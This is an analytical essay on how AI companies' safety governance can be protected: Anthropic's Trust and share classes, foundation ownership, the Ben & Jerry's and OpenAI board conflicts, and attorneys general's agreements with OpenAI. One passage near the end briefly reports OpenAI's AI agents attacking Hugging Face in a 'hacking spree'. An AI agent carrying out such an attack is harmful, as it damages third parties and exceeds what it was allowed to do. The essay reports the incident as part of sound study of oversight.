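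The founders count as "united" if a majority of them agree. Four of the seven can therefore cast the whole 50.1% and win an ordinary shareholder vote even if the other three founders and every outside shareholder oppose them. The number needed falls as founders leave. Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the Founder LLC for 90 days, so if four founders left, it would continue, and two of the remaining three could win an ordinary shareholder vote.

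If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as Class A. Suppose holders of 60% of the Class A votes back an investor's candidate for the board. Class F also splits 60 to 40, and the candidate wins with 60% of the total. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, a deadlock can happen only if someone abstains. Deadlock is more likely with an even number of founders or more than two options.

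The rule sensibly prevents a quarrel among founders from paralysing the company. But it passes control to outside shareholders when the founders disagree about something important, and they could well disagree about safety. A founder designing a similar share might have it follow the trustees in a deadlock instead, at least on questions that affect safety.

Once Class F ends, Class A holds the entire general vote, and the Trust becomes the most powerful single body in the company. The Trust's Class T stock has no expiry date. The founders would still have influence through their Class A shares, about 240 million each at the time of the filing, and Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities cannot revoke.

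The Trust's position has been less safe than the table suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026 and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left the Trust and the shareholders with three directors each, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. The Trust therefore lacked a majority for about five months, although it could have filled the seat itself. Zinner also reports that one of the Trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval were refused and the seat stayed empty, the board would again be divided three to three.

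A simple charter provision can keep vacancies among the Trust's directors from ending their voting majority on the board. It can give those directors a combined majority of the board's votes, however many of them are in office, or it can name substitutes in advance.

The Trust also influences the company's decisions only indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees choose directors and give advice, and the directors supervise the executives. Under the charter that loops examined, Anthropic also had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gives the trustees time to act through the directors they chose, if those directors agree with them.

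The board and the general vote check each other in some cases. Under Delaware's default rule, Anthropic's founders have enough votes, if united, to approve ending its public benefit status. But the board would first have to propose it, and directors chosen by the Trust could refuse. This protection is much better than xAI's, although it would disappear if somebody could take away the Trust's right to choose directors.

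### Who can change or end the Trust's powers

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, described three ways to amend the Trust arrangement, which the company set up that year. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route a "failsafe" against the trustees and wrote that the required supermajority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

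They did not give the size of the supermajority. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic was asking people to rely on the Trust without showing that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The objection was fair, because 55% and 95% are both supermajorities but would offer very different protection in a company with a few large investors.

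An earlier Anthropic charter set two alternative tests for approval, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. One required several approvals, including from a set share of the founders' voting stock, half of the earliest preferred shares (Series A) and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. The other required 85% of all general voting power, excluding the Trust's own shares. AI Lab Watch doubted that these were the terms Anthropic had described in public, and thought the real ones might be in the agreement that governs the Trust, which Anthropic had not published.

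The later charter supports that suspicion. The version that loops read, in force in October 2026, allowed the Trust's special shares to convert to ordinary shares only if the Trust and supermajorities of several share classes consented. The charter alone therefore gave stockholders no way to overrule the trustees, and loops concluded that any such power must be in the then unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its prospectus on 26 October.

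The prospectus's cover only outlines the current position. It says that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove its directors, and that Class E, the employees' stock, can vote "only on certain limited matters". It does not give the procedure for changing or ending the Trust's powers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the whole filing and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This fits Popular AI's description of Class E as a vote on specified protections. Both are commentators' summaries, though, and a court would apply the amendment clauses in the charter and the trust agreement.

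The structure's strength depends on a few details in those clauses, including the share of employees who must agree, whether the founders' part in the decision passes to ordinary shareholders when Class F ends, whether the rule covers mergers, and how much notice the trustees receive.

If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust is well protected from outside investors and from a later chief executive who isn't a founder, but less protected from the founders. If the founders turned against it, the employees would be the last group with a veto.

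Employees have some advantages as voters. They know more about the company's models than most investors do, and there are too many of them to replace quickly. Their voting stock gives them no share of the profits, and they lose it if they join a competitor. But many also own ordinary shares, which may lose value if the Trust delays a release. Management gradually shapes the electorate by deciding whom to hire, promote and dismiss. Staff can also be very loyal to a chief executive. In 2023, an employee revolt helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI (Stokel-Walker, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026).

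The founders' voting share has also changed the effect of the older thresholds. If an 85% rule applied to today's general vote, outside shareholders, who hold at most 49.9%, could not meet it without the founders. The founders, voting together, would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Under a 75% rule, they would need about half. The founders can now veto any change that requires a general supermajority, which protects the Trust for as long as they support it.

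### Trustees who choose their successors

The Trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board. Anthropic says they make this choice "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees serve one-year terms, which the trustees can renew without limit.

Because the trustees choose their own successors, a hostile chief executive can't fill the seats, but the group's character can change quickly from within. All the terms come up within a year, and three of the five trustees could decline to renew the other two. A single bad appointment does little harm, but three would be hard to reverse, because those three would choose all later trustees.

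Short terms also weaken a trustee who disagrees with the others, because he or she has to ask the people he or she has been criticising for another year. Staggered, non-renewable terms of five or six years would remove that pressure and make it slower for any faction to take over, but an ineffective trustee would stay longer.

Who the trustees are may matter as much as how they stay in office. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Bernanke and Stubbs joined in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four comes from AI safety research, so they would probably need their own technical advisers to challenge what the company tells them about a model. But trustees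 who have run or advised large institutions may be better at resisting pressure, and Bernanke has led a body that presidents have tried to influence.

The Trust had an early test of sorts in February 2026, when it gained the right to elect a majority of the board. That same month, Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop. It only had to consult the trustees on this change, and they may have agreed with it. No publicly known dispute has yet required the trustees to use their votes against the founders.

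### Companies owned by foundations

Trusts that hold special shares in AI companies are too new to have a useful record, but foundations have controlled ordinary businesses for much longer, especially in Denmark, where they control Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three-quarters of the votes in the drug maker but owns little more than a quarter of the shares.

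Foundation-owned companies tend to last. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote an estimate by the Danish economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues that about 60% of these companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. If the risk of ending is constant over that period, it is about 1.3% a year for foundation-owned companies and 5.6% for others.

The survival gap probably overstates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so the comparison starts with unusually healthy businesses. A controlling foundation can also refuse takeovers, which end many ordinary companies as separate businesses without harming their work. And a company can survive long after its owners have forgotten what the founder wanted.

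Bosch, the German engineering company, is the closest precedent for Anthropic's Class T. Since the 1960s, a charitable foundation has owned most of Bosch's capital, now about 94%, but has had no vote. A separate partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, holds about 93% of the votes and almost none of the capital. This separation of votes from profits has lasted some sixty years. However, the partnership's members include current and former Bosch executives, so it is much closer to management than a safety function's guardian should be.

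Guardians also use their power for commercial ends. In 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to an American competitor in weight-loss drugs, its foundation and board disagreed about how much of the board to replace. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chairman of the company. A body with enough votes can replace a board, but this foundation did so to make the company more competitive.

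Milton Hershey created a trust to support a school for poor children, and it controls most of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker. That control had protected the company from outsiders for decades, but it didn't protect the company from the trustees. In 2002 they put Hershey up for sale, partly because so much of the school's wealth was in a single stock. They had a respectable argument, since their duty was to the school and a sale would have made its finances safer. Residents and employees protested, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, and a judge temporarily blocked a sale. The trustees then rejected an offer of about $12.5 billion from Wrigley.

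In most of these cases, profit serves the mission. A foundation that pays for research or a school out of dividends wants the company to earn money for a very long time, as do many patient investors. A safety function, however, has to protect people who may have no stake in the company, sometimes by giving up revenue that a competitor will then take. The survival figures are good evidence that a guardian can keep control of a prosperous business, but little evidence of whether it would stop that business from doing something profitable and dangerous.

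Under Danish law, a foundation's board cannot change the foundation's purpose without a public authority's consent, and this rule is worth copying. The founder of a trust for an AI company could name an outside veto holder, such as a court or a state attorney general, whose agreement the trustees, founders and employees would all need before weakening the trust.

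## Giving a board the power to overrule management

Anthropic's Trust is still untested, but two other boards have used unusual powers, and neither board's decision stood. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's tried to end sales of its ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, against its owner's wishes, and in 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman.

Both boards consisted largely of mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors do not choose but who can override investors for the sake of a mission. Ben & Jerry's has nothing to do with dangerous technology, but its board spent 25 years under owners who did not fully share its aims, much longer than any comparable board at an AI company has.

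### What Ben & Jerry's negotiated in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in Vermont in 1978 and mixed its business with progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever accepted a board that it would not control. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, set out the terms from the governing documents. (Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

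Ben & Jerry's board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive it appointed. The other nine went to independent directors, who elected their own successors. The merger agreement barred Unilever from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors requested it in writing, according to *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), published by the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that the company funded.

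Ben & Jerry's board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for the "essential integrity" of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways that a majority of directors reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled nearly everything else, including finance, operations and, through the chief executive, the staff. The parties also agreed that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's would be entitled to an injunction.

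For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private, though the directors sometimes considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that the closure would betray the social mission, and that Unilever kept the plant open. This account comes from the board's complaint in a later lawsuit, so it is hardly neutral, but it suggests that a private objection to one specific decision can work.

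### The decision on Israel and Unilever's countermove

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and his territory included West Bank settlements. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan how to end sales in the settlements. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements while still selling in Israel. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

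The announcement also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had that line added against the board's wishes. The directors disowned it in a statement to NBC News and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement. The board had authority over the company's values, but the people who ran its website reported to the chief executive.

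At least half a dozen US states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period, although it had also just reported disappointing results. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, though more of the fall over that longer period could have had other causes. Fried and Reiter also list the departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, as a consequence. But Jope announced his retirement more than a year later, after a bid for another company's consumer health business had failed and an activist investor had joined the board, so the ice cream dispute may have played only a small part.

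Zinger, the licensee whose contract the board had tried to end, sued both companies. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the local business and the rights he needed to run it for as long as he liked in Israel and the territories Israel controls. These included the Hebrew version of the trademark and the right to register an Arabic one.

The board could veto licensing by the chief executive, but Unilever had made this transfer itself. The directors still had a respectable case, because another clause barred Unilever from preventing the board from doing its job. They sued in July. In August a federal judge declined to block the transfer because the board had not shown irreparable harm, even though the merger agreement had acknowledged such harm in advance. The sides settled in December 2022, before any court had decided whether Unilever had broken the agreement.

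Under the settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose. A later amendment added $2 million a year, for at least ten years, to support Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked donations and censored the company's statements on Gaza.

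### How the owner emptied the board

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). As the new company took over, it amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws. One amendment set a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which made three directors ineligible, including Mittal, who had been on the board since 2008 according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). The other required directors to sign Magnum's code of business integrity, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, leaving two linked to the parent company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum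 Feud* (2026).

Magnum did this without the written request that the merger agreement required for removing a director, because it changed who was eligible to serve instead of formally dismissing anyone. The directors call it a purge, and Unilever calls it a lawful application of the governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). The design flaw is that the owner could introduce a nine-year limit during a dispute and apply it to the directors who were suing. The limit itself is reasonable, and many boards would benefit from one.

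Few people expected this weakness. In spring 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) compared several ways of protecting a company's mission and found the make-up of the Ben & Jerry's board "surprisingly resilient", far more so than contractual promises. The board had by then survived two lawsuits and a public campaign against its chair, but it lasted less than a year longer.

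The owners also cut off the foundation's funding. It had received about $5 million a year, but the shareholders' agreement guaranteed charitable contributions for a minimum of only ten years after the merger, so by 2025 Unilever may have been paying mainly out of habit. Unilever stopped paying that year and accused the trustees of resisting an audit. The audit later found that the foundation's financial controls were deficient, which the foundation disputes. Magnum then ordered the foundation to leave its offices by 15 July 2026, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (2026).

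On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. Stempel (2026) reported in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Castel ruled the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own right over payments that Unilever allegedly missed.

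Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen argues that the company added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments gave it the governance that the merger agreement requires (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Mittal is separately suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. In September Magnum accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct as chair (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*).

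Brady (2026) reported in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that, at the start of December, the lawsuits were continuing and the foundation expected to close by the end of the year. The brand's sales had grown 9% in 2026, and it still ran campaigns, including one to support refugees in Britain. Some of the social mission has continued, but managers now choose the causes without the directors who used to oppose them.

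Three changes to the drafting would have made the owners' task harder.

| Protection in 2000 | How it failed | Stronger clause |
|---|---|---|
| The owner could remove independent directors only at their own majority's request | The owner changed the rules on who could serve | Any change to eligibility, term limits or codes of conduct needs the same consent, and applies only to later appointments |
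| The board could veto licensing by the chief executive | The owner transferred the rights itself | The veto binds the owner, its other subsidiaries and any later buyer |
| The company could seek an injunction | The directors had no right to sue in the company's name | Any two guardians may sue for the company, with legal costs set aside in advance |

The right to sue matters most, because the other two clauses depend on it. But two determined directors could use it to tie up a company in court for years. Requiring fast arbitration first would reduce that risk.

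### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had much more formal power than Ben & Jerry's directors did. From 2019, the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary that employed the staff and raised money from investors. The directors elected and removed one another, and their mission took precedence over profit. The subsidiary warned every investor that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation".

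The board had six members in November 2023:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive
- Greg Brockman, the chair
- Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist
- Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University
- Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive
- Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation

On 17 November the last four dismissed Altman as chief executive and director, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They apparently acted partly out of concern that he was releasing products too quickly and too secretively. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest. The directors appear to have acted within their powers, although Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused them of breaching their duties by letting the company collapse. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be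 consistent with the board's mission".

Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, learned of the dismissal a few minutes before it happened. It publicly reaffirmed its support for the new leadership but privately pressed for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft responded by offering Altman, Brockman and their colleagues a new research team of their own.

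The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal. On 22 November the directors gave in and agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by two new directors. Microsoft gained an observer's seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

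Nothing in OpenAI's legal documents required the directors to reverse their decision. They could have refused to resign, but they would probably have been left in control of a company with very few staff. Microsoft's offer to hire the employees also undermined the argument that destroying OpenAI might serve the mission, because if they had left, most of them would have continued the same research at a company where nobody was charged with protecting that mission.

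Employees had money at stake as well as loyalty to Altman, since many owned equity and Thrive was due to lead a purchase of their shares. If a board controls a company's votes but cannot make its staff stay, a rival employer with enough money and computers has more power over the staff than the board does.

At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury decided against Musk on 18 May, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino. Their testimony supports the reason the board gave publicly in 2023. It also makes the dismissal look more like an ordinary dispute about honesty and less like a pure test of whether a board can enforce safety. But the directors had given employees very little evidence in 2023 to weigh against Altman's popularity, and the testimony came two and a half years too late to influence them.

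Before a board dismisses a popular chief executive, it needs an explanation it can publish that day, a successor who has agreed to stay under pressure, and some idea of what its largest partner will do. These are harder to arrange in secret, but anyone the directors consult might warn the chief executive.

A narrower power, such as ordering the company to hold back one model for three months, would have given far fewer employees a reason to revolt, because they would have kept their jobs, their shares and their boss.

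### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's current structure includes such a power. In October 2025 the subsidiary became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owned 26% of the shares at the time, but it appoints every director of the company through a special class of stock. It can also veto changes to the company's public purpose and some major transactions. The company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

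Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. Microsoft held 27% of the company in October 2025, and other investors and staff held 47%. If votes followed those stakes, Microsoft had about 36% of the votes outside the Foundation (27 out of 74) and could have blocked a removal alone. The Foundation could also fill the empty seats immediately with its own choices.

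In December 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. But if it had to overrule the company, most of the Foundation's directors would be overruling a decision they had taken part in. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so an early majority that favours management could last a long time.

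OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the main exception. It began in 2024 as an advisory body, but now belongs to the Foundation and can veto the company's actions on safety and security. It can require changes to a model or halt the model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The attorneys general of Delaware and California required its chair to be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The full list of the committee's powers is not public.

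It is also unclear whether the committee has ever used its power to halt a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, citing the confidentiality of the committee's work. The slowdown of the Astra model in August 2026 does not settle the question, because management appears to have accepted it. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. But without revealing anything about the models, the committee could publish each year how many releases it had reviewed, delayed and stopped. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has never needed to use its veto or has been afraid to.

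Fried told Gioino that the directors are no more constrained than those of 2023, but are "probably not going to do anything crazy" for now. He also argued that a structure has to work under successors who are less congenial than the people who set it up. He was concerned about reckless overseers, but his argument also applies to compliant ones. A future Foundation could appoint a chair who never objects, and the committee's powers on paper would stay the same.

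### DeepMind's failed negotiations

The AI laboratory DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, never obtained a board of this kind. DeepMind's founders believed no single company should control very powerful AI, so they spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. One option was a form that nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

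DeepMind's founders were negotiating with Google after it had already bought their company. Google also had an understandable reason to refuse, since it was paying for expensive research and would have had less say over the results. The board of Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, got its terms written into the merger agreement while Unilever still needed the board's approval for the sale. A founder who wants a board that can overrule management should therefore settle the board's powers before taking the money.

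### Whether guardians do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter think that founders who install guardians make three assumptions: that a company should serve society as well as its investors, that directors chosen by investors will not do this, and that self-appointed guardians can. They doubt the last assumption because guardians answer to nobody, and because a mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to reward them for achieving it. Guardians may therefore do too much, harming investors and defeating their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this combination of harms "double trouble" and the danger of it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

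Fried and Reiter's point about accountability is strong, because the Ben & Jerry's directors imposed large costs on Unilever and bore few of them. The claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their aim is less well supported. Sales continued in the West Bank, and Zinger's position improved. But Zinger did not receive the English trademarks, and the directors obtained a promise of at least $20 million over ten years for Palestinian farmers. Fried and Reiter count such payments only as a cost to Unilever.

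They also argue that the directors went beyond the historical mission, which the founding documents described as "nonpartisan" and illustrated with priorities such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk. That is a fair reading, but the directors' reading was defensible too, because the mission statement also included ending injustices in "local, national and international communities". A mission this broad lets guardians pursue their own causes. A safety function needs a narrower mission, for example a list of the dangers it may act on and the evidence it must produce before acting.

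The result at OpenAI is just as hard to judge. Altman stayed, while Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the company's more safety-minded researchers, left in 2024 and founded competing companies. This may have made OpenAI less safe. But both had signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and they might have left anyway, so nobody can know how OpenAI would have developed if the directors had done nothing.

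Critics more often say that guardians do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that a drift towards profit may be "inevitable". As Fried and Reiter summarise it, the note describes employees paid in shares as "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than the mission. Fried and Reiter also cite other scholars who point to pressure from investors who provide money in stages, from large partners and from founders whom the company cannot do without.

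The events of November 2023 fit this view at least as well as they fit Fried and Reiter's. Employees with equity, a large partner and a valuable founder all opposed the guardians, who lost within five days. Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to stop may be another example.

The two criticisms can be reconciled. At both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the guardians had less actual power than formal power. Guardians who recognise such a gap will tend to avoid confrontation and do too little, while those who don't may attempt something they cannot carry through. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, which is consistent with this explanation. If this is right, a founder gains little by choosing bolder or more cautious guardians, and should concentrate on bringing their actual power closer to their formal power.

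### What three companies can show

Fried and Reiter find only three companies whose guardians had missions sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Bosch, Novo Nordisk and Hershey because the conflict at those companies is less sharp. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves a very small sample.

Both companies whose investors could not remove the guardians had a crisis. Two cases are too few to be decisive, because even if each such company had only a 40% chance of a crisis, both would have one 16% of the time.

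Anthropic's Trust has had no crisis, but it is only about three years old. Ben & Jerry's ran for about 21 years before its crisis and OpenAI's 2019 structure for nearly five, which makes two crises in about 26 company-years, or roughly 8% a year. At that rate, a company with guardians would have a 78% chance of getting through its first three years without a crisis (0.92³). The Trust's record is therefore almost no evidence that its rules on removing trustees have made it safer.

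The calculation applies the same risk every year to an ice cream maker and an AI company, though their risks surely differ. At an AI company, both the stakes and the financial cost of a delay rise with each model. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that their sample is small and that guardians might work indefinitely elsewhere. They predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. According to Gioino, neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new companies guardians, which supports the prediction so far.

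### Who should be able to remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter would let a supermajority of investors dismiss the guardians, an arrangement they call a "kill switch". They expect that the threat of dismissal alone would usually keep guardians from making extreme decisions, but they concede that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. They take Anthropic as their model, although its later filings suggest that founders and employees hold much of the power to dismiss guardians there.

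For a safety function, that drawback is very serious. Investors are most likely to agree to remove the guardians just after they have blocked something extremely profitable, which may be when the block is most justified. A hostile chief executive could also campaign among shareholders to remove them. But guardians whom nobody can remove are also dangerous, and could stop useful safety work.

A founder can separate the power to remove guardians from the power to replace them. Holders of, say, 80% of the votes could dismiss the guardians, but an outside body such as a court or a university would choose the successors from people without a stake in the company. The charter would prevent shareholders from abolishing the seats. Any decision to halt a model would stay in force for six months after the dismissal, unless the new guardians lifted it. Investors could then dismiss reckless or incompetent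 guardians, but could not be sure of getting the model released.

Six months is a long time in AI, and a small company might not survive the delay. The founder could shorten the period for a company with little cash, or let the new guardians review the decision within 30 days. No charter can stop staff from leaving for a competitor, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do. But the company can make a halt less costly for them by guaranteeing that scheduled pay, share awards and share sales still go ahead.

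## Giving outsiders the means to notice and enforce

A protection that only insiders can enforce depends on the people it restrains. If a company's directors, trustees and managers all decide to ignore a veto over releases or a reserved budget, nobody is left to object. Even insiders who do object may be unable to enforce the protection. The directors of Ben & Jerry's went to court and learned that the merger agreement gave them no right to sue on the company's behalf.

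Outsiders can have three kinds of power over a company. The power to know is a right to information. The power to object is a chance to oppose a decision before it takes effect. The power to compel is the ability to get an order, usually from a court, that the company must obey.

| Outsider | Power to know | Power to object | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Subpoenas, agreed meetings and notices | During a notice period | Lawsuits |
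| European Commission | Can demand documents and test models | During an investigation | Fines and limits on sales |
| Shareholder | Public reports | Votes, if the shares carry any | Lawsuits, with a large enough stake |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company shows it | Can publish its opinion | None |
| Individual member of Congress | Whatever the company chooses to answer | Can publish a letter | None |

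In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI for more information, including logs, about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI replied but did not send the logs, according to Casar's office (2026). Casar could not compel OpenAI to provide them, because an individual member of Congress cannot issue a subpoena.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had the power to issue a subpoena and did so at the end of September as part of an ongoing formal investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of stonewalling the state's investigations and lacking proper safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If the accusation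 of stonewalling is right, even a subpoena achieves little until a court enforces it.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

The most detailed outside check on an AI company's safety function came from OpenAI's restructuring. In December 2024, the company proposed separating its business from the nonprofit that controlled it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes how former employees and independent experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. OpenAI dropped the separation in May 2025, and that October both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for a list of commitments.

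The officials had this influence because they supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI also wanted something from the officials, and the best time to ask a company for a safeguard is when it wants something in return.

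The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) has 28 clauses. These are the ones that matter most for safety:

- **Mission (8).** The agreement commits the company to the charter rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security questions.
- **Approval (9).** The nonprofit keeps its Safety and Security Committee, and a contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has to send the attorney general that contract and any material amendment.
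- **The chair (10).** The committee's chair, who stays off the company's board, may attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- **Halting a release (11).** OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, which includes stopping a release.
- **Risks to the public (12).** OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others.
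- **Access (13).** The company must give the nonprofit the models, research and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- **Separate directors (14).** Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- **Reports and meetings (17 and 18).** The company publishes a report on its mission every year. Its senior managers are available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.
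- **Advance notice (19).** The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a material reduction in its right to appoint directors.

The notice clause is well drafted. The 21-day notice period does not start until the attorney general has all the material facts, and the attorney general's office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. This rules out the kind of vague explanation that presidents once sent Congress when they removed inspectors general.

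Delaware secured much the same commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

### What happens after a breach

Disputes under California's agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines, so the attorney general would probably ask the court to order OpenAI to comply. Both attorneys general also keep their ordinary powers over charities. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that opposed the original plan, argues that they could intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. That would be hard to prove, because the committee's members would say they had judged the model safe enough, and courts tend to defer to directors who can show they considered the evidence.

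The agreement ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both consent in writing. This gives a veto to someone no chief executive can dismiss, which most protections inside AI companies do not do. But both attorneys general are elected politicians, and a later one could release OpenAI from its promises or never enforce them. Having two of them helps, because hostile new leadership at OpenAI could escape those promises only if both failed to hold the company to them.

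The agreement has a larger gap in clause 2. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of stock, and its own board decides whether to give that stock up. Giving up the stock would change who controls the company, so the attorney general would probably receive notice, but the agreement does not let the attorney general forbid it. To stop it, the attorney general would have to argue in court that the directors had breached their duties to the charity.

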